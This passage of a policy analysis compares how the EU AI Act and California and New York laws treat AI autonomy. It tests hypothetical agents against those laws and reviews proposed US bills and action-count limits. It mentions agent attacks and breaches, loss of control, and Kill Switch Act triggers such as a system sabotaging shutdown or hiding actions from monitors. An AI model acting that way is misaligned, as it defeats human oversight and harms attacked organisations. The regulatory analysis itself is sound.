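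The best argument for this view is that a duty to report every serious loss of control would give authorities at least a basic list of incidents without relying on subpoenas or news stories. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and Virkkunen complained that she lacked an overall picture.

One can also argue that SB 53 worked as intended. The legislature set its thresholds at mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, and a break-in that hurt nobody falls far below them. Other laws cover smaller harms, as Bonta's lawsuit shows. A low threshold could also give a small office more reports than it can handle. If ten developers each had 80 incidents, the office would receive 800 reports, many of them probably minor. And OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the main incidents publicly anyway.

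This is a good reason to keep the definition of catastrophic risk narrow, but a weaker reason to require an injury before a developer must report a loss of control. A state can reserve its strictest safety duties for catastrophes and still require developers to report events that might lead to one. Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting because the company decides which incidents to disclose and how much to explain.

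OpenAI now supports part of this change. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack and probably Anthropic's breaches. It would cover the Australian incident only if the agent had to get past a security control to reach the files. The state would still need a reporting duty, such as the proposed 48-hour rule, to learn what the monitoring found.

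## Autonomy as a ground for regulating a model and as an element of harm

In the EU, autonomy can help bring a model under extra rules. In California and New York, it helps define the disasters that developers already covered by the law must plan for. An agent can therefore count as highly autonomous under one law but not another.

### The two designs side by side

| | EU criterion (Annex XIII) | Autonomous-conduct clause |
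|---|---|---|
| What autonomy describes | A capability of the model | A particular course of conduct, and how closely people oversaw it |
| Who judges it | The Commission, sometimes after an alert from the scientific panel | The developer at first, and later perhaps the Attorney General and a court |
| When | Once the model exists, with no deadline | Before release, when the developer assesses risks, and again after an incident |
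| On what evidence | Benchmarks, evaluations and product documentation | Forecasts of what the model might do unsupervised; after an incident, logs and records of approvals |
| What follows | The provider has all four duties for systemic-risk models | A large developer must cover the risk in its safety framework, and any frontier developer may have to report an incident |

If a bank buys an agent that can work alone for 12 hours in tests, and its staff read and approve every payment the agent makes, the Commission could still count the test results towards designation. Under the state clause, the agent's ability to work alone would not matter, because the payments have meaningful oversight. If someone left a much weaker agent alone with the same accounts, its payments would lack meaningful oversight, but its test results would not support designation.

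*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes an agent's capability (how well it performs on benchmarks) from its autonomy (how independently of its user it acts). By these definitions, the EU criterion mostly concerns capability, despite its wording, and the state clause concerns autonomy. According to the survey, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are insufficient. The Commission could use such benchmarks to find out what a model can do alone, but not how far people let it act alone.

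*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, treats autonomy as "a deliberate design decision". A developer can build a useful agent on a powerful model and still involve the user at every step. On this view, strictly speaking, only the finished agent has a level of autonomy, not the model. This is another reason to read "level of autonomy" in Annex XIII as a model's ability to work alone.

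### Three models under both designs

The following models are hypothetical. The small agent and the medium agent can complete long software projects without help, and their developers sell them with a browser and a command line. The large text model only answers questions, and its developer gives it no tools.

| Model | Training compute | EU AI Act | California and New York | Does autonomy affect whether the law applies? |
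|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small agent | 6 × 10^24 | The Commission may designate it | Not a frontier model | Yes, in the EU only |
| Medium agent | 3 × 10^25 | The law presumes that it is a systemic-risk model | Not a frontier model | No, unless the provider contests the presumption |
| Large text model | 3 × 10^26 | Same presumption | Frontier model | No |

**The small agent** is a candidate for designation because its autonomy and tools could count as evidence that it matches the leading models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar argument for a protein model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. It relies on Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences as a type of input or output, and accepts that the Commission would still have to find high-impact capabilities. The small agent's case would rest on point (e) of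 the annex instead. The agent would also be easier to call general-purpose than ESM3, since software work covers more kinds of task than protein design.

Another 4 × 10^24 operations of training would bring the small agent to the EU threshold, after which its autonomy would hardly matter to its classification. To reach the state threshold, it would need 9.4 × 10^25 operations beyond its original training, nearly 16 times the compute originally used.

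**The medium agent** shows how much the state laws depend on compute. Suppose it attacks a payment company with no human supervising it and destroys $2 billion of property. The conduct and damage match the definition of catastrophic risk, but the definition covers only frontier models, so the developer has no duty to report the attack. According to AGORA's text, if the developer has also trained a frontier model, SB 53 encourages it to report serious incidents involving its other foundation models but does not require it to.

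**The large text model** is in scope everywhere. Its provider has the EU's four duties, though the lack of tools should shorten some of the risk assessments. In California and New York, its developer could more easily argue that an unsupervised cyberattack is not a material risk, because the model cannot send commands to another computer.

However, the developer could not ignore the autonomous-conduct clause altogether. A customer might connect the model to tools, and theft by false pretense does not require tools, since a model could persuade people to send money to the wrong account. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out more generally that AI can affect the physical world by influencing what people do.

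Autonomy appears in all three laws, but for these three models it could change the scope of a law only in the EU's decision about the small agent.

### The errors each design invites

A capability test can burden the provider of a model that never works unsupervised. For example, the small agent's provider might offer it only inside a product for hospital administrators, who must approve every action and cannot switch off the approval step. If the model were designated, the provider would still have to carry out the full set of risk assessments.

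The provider has two possible answers. First, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not enough, because the model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. On that reading, permanent supervision could be a reason not to designate the model. Second, the European Commission's copy of recital 111 allows thresholds and benchmarks to reflect how a provider will place a model on the market.

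Some of the duties, such as cybersecurity, make sense even for a closely supervised model, because the provider could remove the approval step in an update and a thief who copied the weights would run the model without it. The duties would waste effort mainly by requiring repeated tests of long unsupervised runs that no customer can start.

The EU test can also miss harm from weak models. A company might let a weak model manage thousands of customers' accounts for months without checking it. The model would do badly on benchmarks, so point (e) would give the Commission little reason to designate it, unless the Commission treated the scale of the model's independent activity as an impact in itself.

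The state clause has the reverse weakness. It concerns how people actually use a model, but it applies only to developers that already meet the compute threshold. A developer below the threshold would not be covered even if its model caused a disaster.

Within that group, the clause can miss attacks that a person directs. If courts read "meaningful" loosely, it can also miss dangerous conduct that a person supervises only nominally. The EU criterion avoids both problems because a model's test results do not depend on how carefully its user supervises it or whether that user has criminal aims.

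### The case for the EU design

The main argument for designation is that it can adapt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Governor Newsom's expert group, cited Annex XIII and the scientific panel's power to issue alerts as examples of flexibility. It recommended that policymakers be able to change both the numbers in a threshold and "the metrics altogether". California did not adopt this flexibility, since its Department of Technology can only recommend such changes to the Legislature.

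Compute thresholds also become outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the gap between the EU and state thresholds, in about 20 months. Better methods also let developers train more capable models with the same compute. A fixed threshold can therefore cover models that are no longer unusual and miss efficient new ones.

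Training compute also doesn't reflect what happens when a model runs. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing compute-threshold regimes impose no obligations on inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers or actions. Point (e) can at least account for what inference adds, because the Commission could give an agent enough time during testing to show what it can do.

SB 53's findings state that smaller or less advanced models may come to pose a significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". In the EU, the Commission could designate such a model without a new law.

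Designation also allows regulators to act before anyone is harmed. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models "rather than waiting for a major incident", in the article's paraphrase. Her point was about enforcement in general, but it also applies to designation, because a finding that an agent can break into networks on its own is much more useful before the agent has done so.

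The most serious objection to a flexible test is that its value depends on the evidence and authority behind it. The California report called thresholds based on risk evaluations promising, but said it was unclear which evaluations were trustworthy enough to support one. It also noted that test results exist only after a developer has built the model. By then it is too late to require careful choices about the training data, and the developer may not have known to prepare.

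This objection is stronger against the autonomy criterion than against the EU system as a whole. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) described the compute threshold as the most concrete of the EU's routes to classification, and nearly all classification still relies on it. The Commission appears never to have designated a model under Annex XIII, and its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, so its power to act early on autonomy is mostly theoretical for now. The power still has value because the Commission can start using it as tests improve, while the states would need new legislation.

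### The case for the state design

Developers can predict whether the state laws will apply to them, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model intending to use more than 10^26 operations. A company that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations knows it is a frontier developer on the first day of training, long before anyone can test how well the model works autonomously.

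The threshold also limits the number of companies affected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds as targeted and low in regulatory burden, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year. Smaller developers do not have to prove that their models are harmless. The California Legislature similarly wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

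The narrow definition of harm lets a developer concentrate on weapons, unsupervised attacks and escapes from control instead of every possible misuse. The California report likewise recommended that an incident-reporting system begin with tightly defined harms, because broad criteria in other fields had sometimes made useful reports hard to find among trivial ones. It also recommended that regulators review those criteria as they learned from the reports.

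A law can also describe a harmful result and let companies decide how to prevent it, so that it doesn't go out of date when developers invent a new kind of agent. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that such rules are less absolute than they look. Companies can reduce risk but not eliminate it, so regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, and the standard becomes something like due diligence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act start from that weaker standard, since they require developers to manage catastrophic risks but do not penalise a disaster as such.

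The hardest objection to answer is that the compute threshold is predictable but in the wrong place. The medium agent could be better at breaking into networks than the large text model, yet only the large text model's developer has duties. A company that wanted to avoid those duties could stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations and improve its agent by giving it better tools and more time.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a model crosses a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises existing thresholds, including the EU's, for relying on figures that developers report themselves. No authority it studied had an independent technical way to confirm those figures.

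The predictability comes from the compute threshold, not the autonomy wording. Nobody can say with confidence how much attention makes oversight "meaningful", and the developer is usually the first to decide. The California report mentions an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it covered them, which led to "widespread null compliance". A developer that classifies its own incidents has a similar incentive to find that someone was supervising.

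A state legislature could therefore change the autonomy test without changing the threshold. It could remove the oversight test for cyberattacks, or require developers to keep evidence of the oversight they rely on. Neither change would make it harder for a company to know whether the law applies to it.

### Proposals that combine compute with conduct or capability

The California report suggested that training compute, if a law uses it at all, may work best as an easy first filter, followed by closer scrutiny. For example, a state could set the filter at 5 × 10^24 operations and then apply its main duties only to models that testing shows to have dangerous capabilities, including autonomous ones. Both agents and the large text model in the example would be tested. The agents might then have duties, and the text model could have fewer than it has now.

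This differs from the EU system, where passing the compute threshold normally leads straight to the full duties. A two-stage test would be fairer to large models that pose little risk, but it would require testing far more models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a simpler way to add flexibility, arguing that any federal version of SB 53 should let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers. The agency could then extend the law to the small agent after seeing what it could do, much as the Commission can. The group also wanted agencies to set minimum standards and have emergency powers, neither of which SB 53 provides.

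A bill in Congress comes closer to combining the two designs. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the bill would generally cover systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company would also need at least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology.

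Whether this covers the medium agent depends on the price of computing. If a rented chip performs 1.5 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and costs $3, the training compute would cost:

3 × 10^25 ÷ (1.5 × 10^18) × $3 = $60 million

At those assumed prices, the bill would not cover the medium agent. Training would cost $12 million for the small agent and $600 million for the large text model, so the bill would cover only the large text model, as the state laws do. Falling prices would let developers use more compute without being covered, which is odd for a law about increasingly powerful systems.

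The bill would change more for models already in scope. The Homeland Security secretary could issue an emergency order if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors or pursued a goal its developer never intended. The secretary could also issue one if unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. SB 53 already requires reports of some smaller incidents, such as a loss of control that injures one person, but it grants no comparable emergency power.

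None of the triggers that Anadolu lists depends on how closely a person was supervising the system, so a company could not avoid an order under the bill by showing that an employee had clicked "approve". But an attack that a hacker planned and directed might still fall outside the damage trigger, which concerns unintended conduct.

The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four cosponsors, would instead require audits and assessments based on a developer's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would add the verification and emergency powers that SB 53 lacks, but a small company's highly autonomous agent might receive less scrutiny than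 a large company's chatbot. The California report cautioned against general tests of company size for this reason, and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model.

### Duties based on measured autonomy

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would regulate agents directly by how long they act without human involvement. He rejects training compute as a sufficient test because agents can gain much of their ability from reasoning at the time of use. He thinks measuring inference compute instead would not solve the problem, because its effects are less well understood, many copies of an agent can work in parallel, one run can reuse the results of another, and an agent that keeps learning blurs the difference between training and use.

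His alternative counts actions, such as calls to outside software. Developers would first exclude any action that is dangerous by itself. If there were enough evidence that all sequences of 99 permitted actions posed a very low risk, the agent could take 100 in a row. It would then have to stop, or continue only under a person's careful supervision. Once sequences of 100 had proved safe enough, the limit could rise to 101. The limit could also rise in larger steps, just as experience with models trained on 10^24 operations might support training one on 10^25.

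Under one version of the scheme, a developer or the company deploying the agent would give a regulator the list of permitted actions, the limit on consecutive actions, and evidence that shorter sequences were safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. The requirement would cover the small and medium agents regardless of their training compute, and it would be much stronger than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

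The proposal has practical problems, some of which Osogami admits. A command line allows so many actions that a developer could hardly show each one to be safe. He accepts that an agent with such an open-ended set of actions is "not yet fit for deployment", but this standard would rule out many ordinary coding agents.

A limit on each agent's actions may also fail to constrain a large group. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 agents took roughly 25 recorded actions each, so a limit of 100 per agent would not have stopped them. Osogami would count the connected actions of cooperating agents together, for a total of about 17,600 in this case. He has no solution for agents that happen to work towards the same result without communicating.

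*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates instead of a fixed count. An independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The same model could have one certificate for summarising documents with little supervision and a stricter one for making payments. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases its framework for agents' autonomy levels on a similar distinction.

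Certificates would avoid the argument over whose tools count under Annex XIII, because they would apply to the finished agent, including its tools. They would also place a duty on the start-up that builds an agent from another company's model. Such a start-up has no duties under the state laws and few under the EU's rules for models. But the start-up might need a new certificate whenever it changed a prompt or added a tool, which could happen several times a day.

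The Stop Rogue AI Act, the federal proposal most directly about agents, is less demanding. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on 9 September but had not formally introduced it when WLRN described it a week later. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, to develop guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. WLRN's summary mentions neither a compute threshold nor a measured limit on autonomy. Without a compute threshold, the guidelines could be relevant to all three sizes of developer in the example.

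The EU could adopt part of these ideas without a new law, through a delegated act that defines "level of autonomy" in Annex XIII by the longest task or sequence of actions that a model can reliably complete without help. The act could not use that measure to limit how agents operate, because designation leads only to the duties in Article 55. California's Legislature could write a limit into SB 53, but simply capping the number of actions would still allow nominal supervision. With a limit of 100 actions between approvals, an employee who clicked "continue" 23 times without reading anything could let an agent take 2,400 actions.
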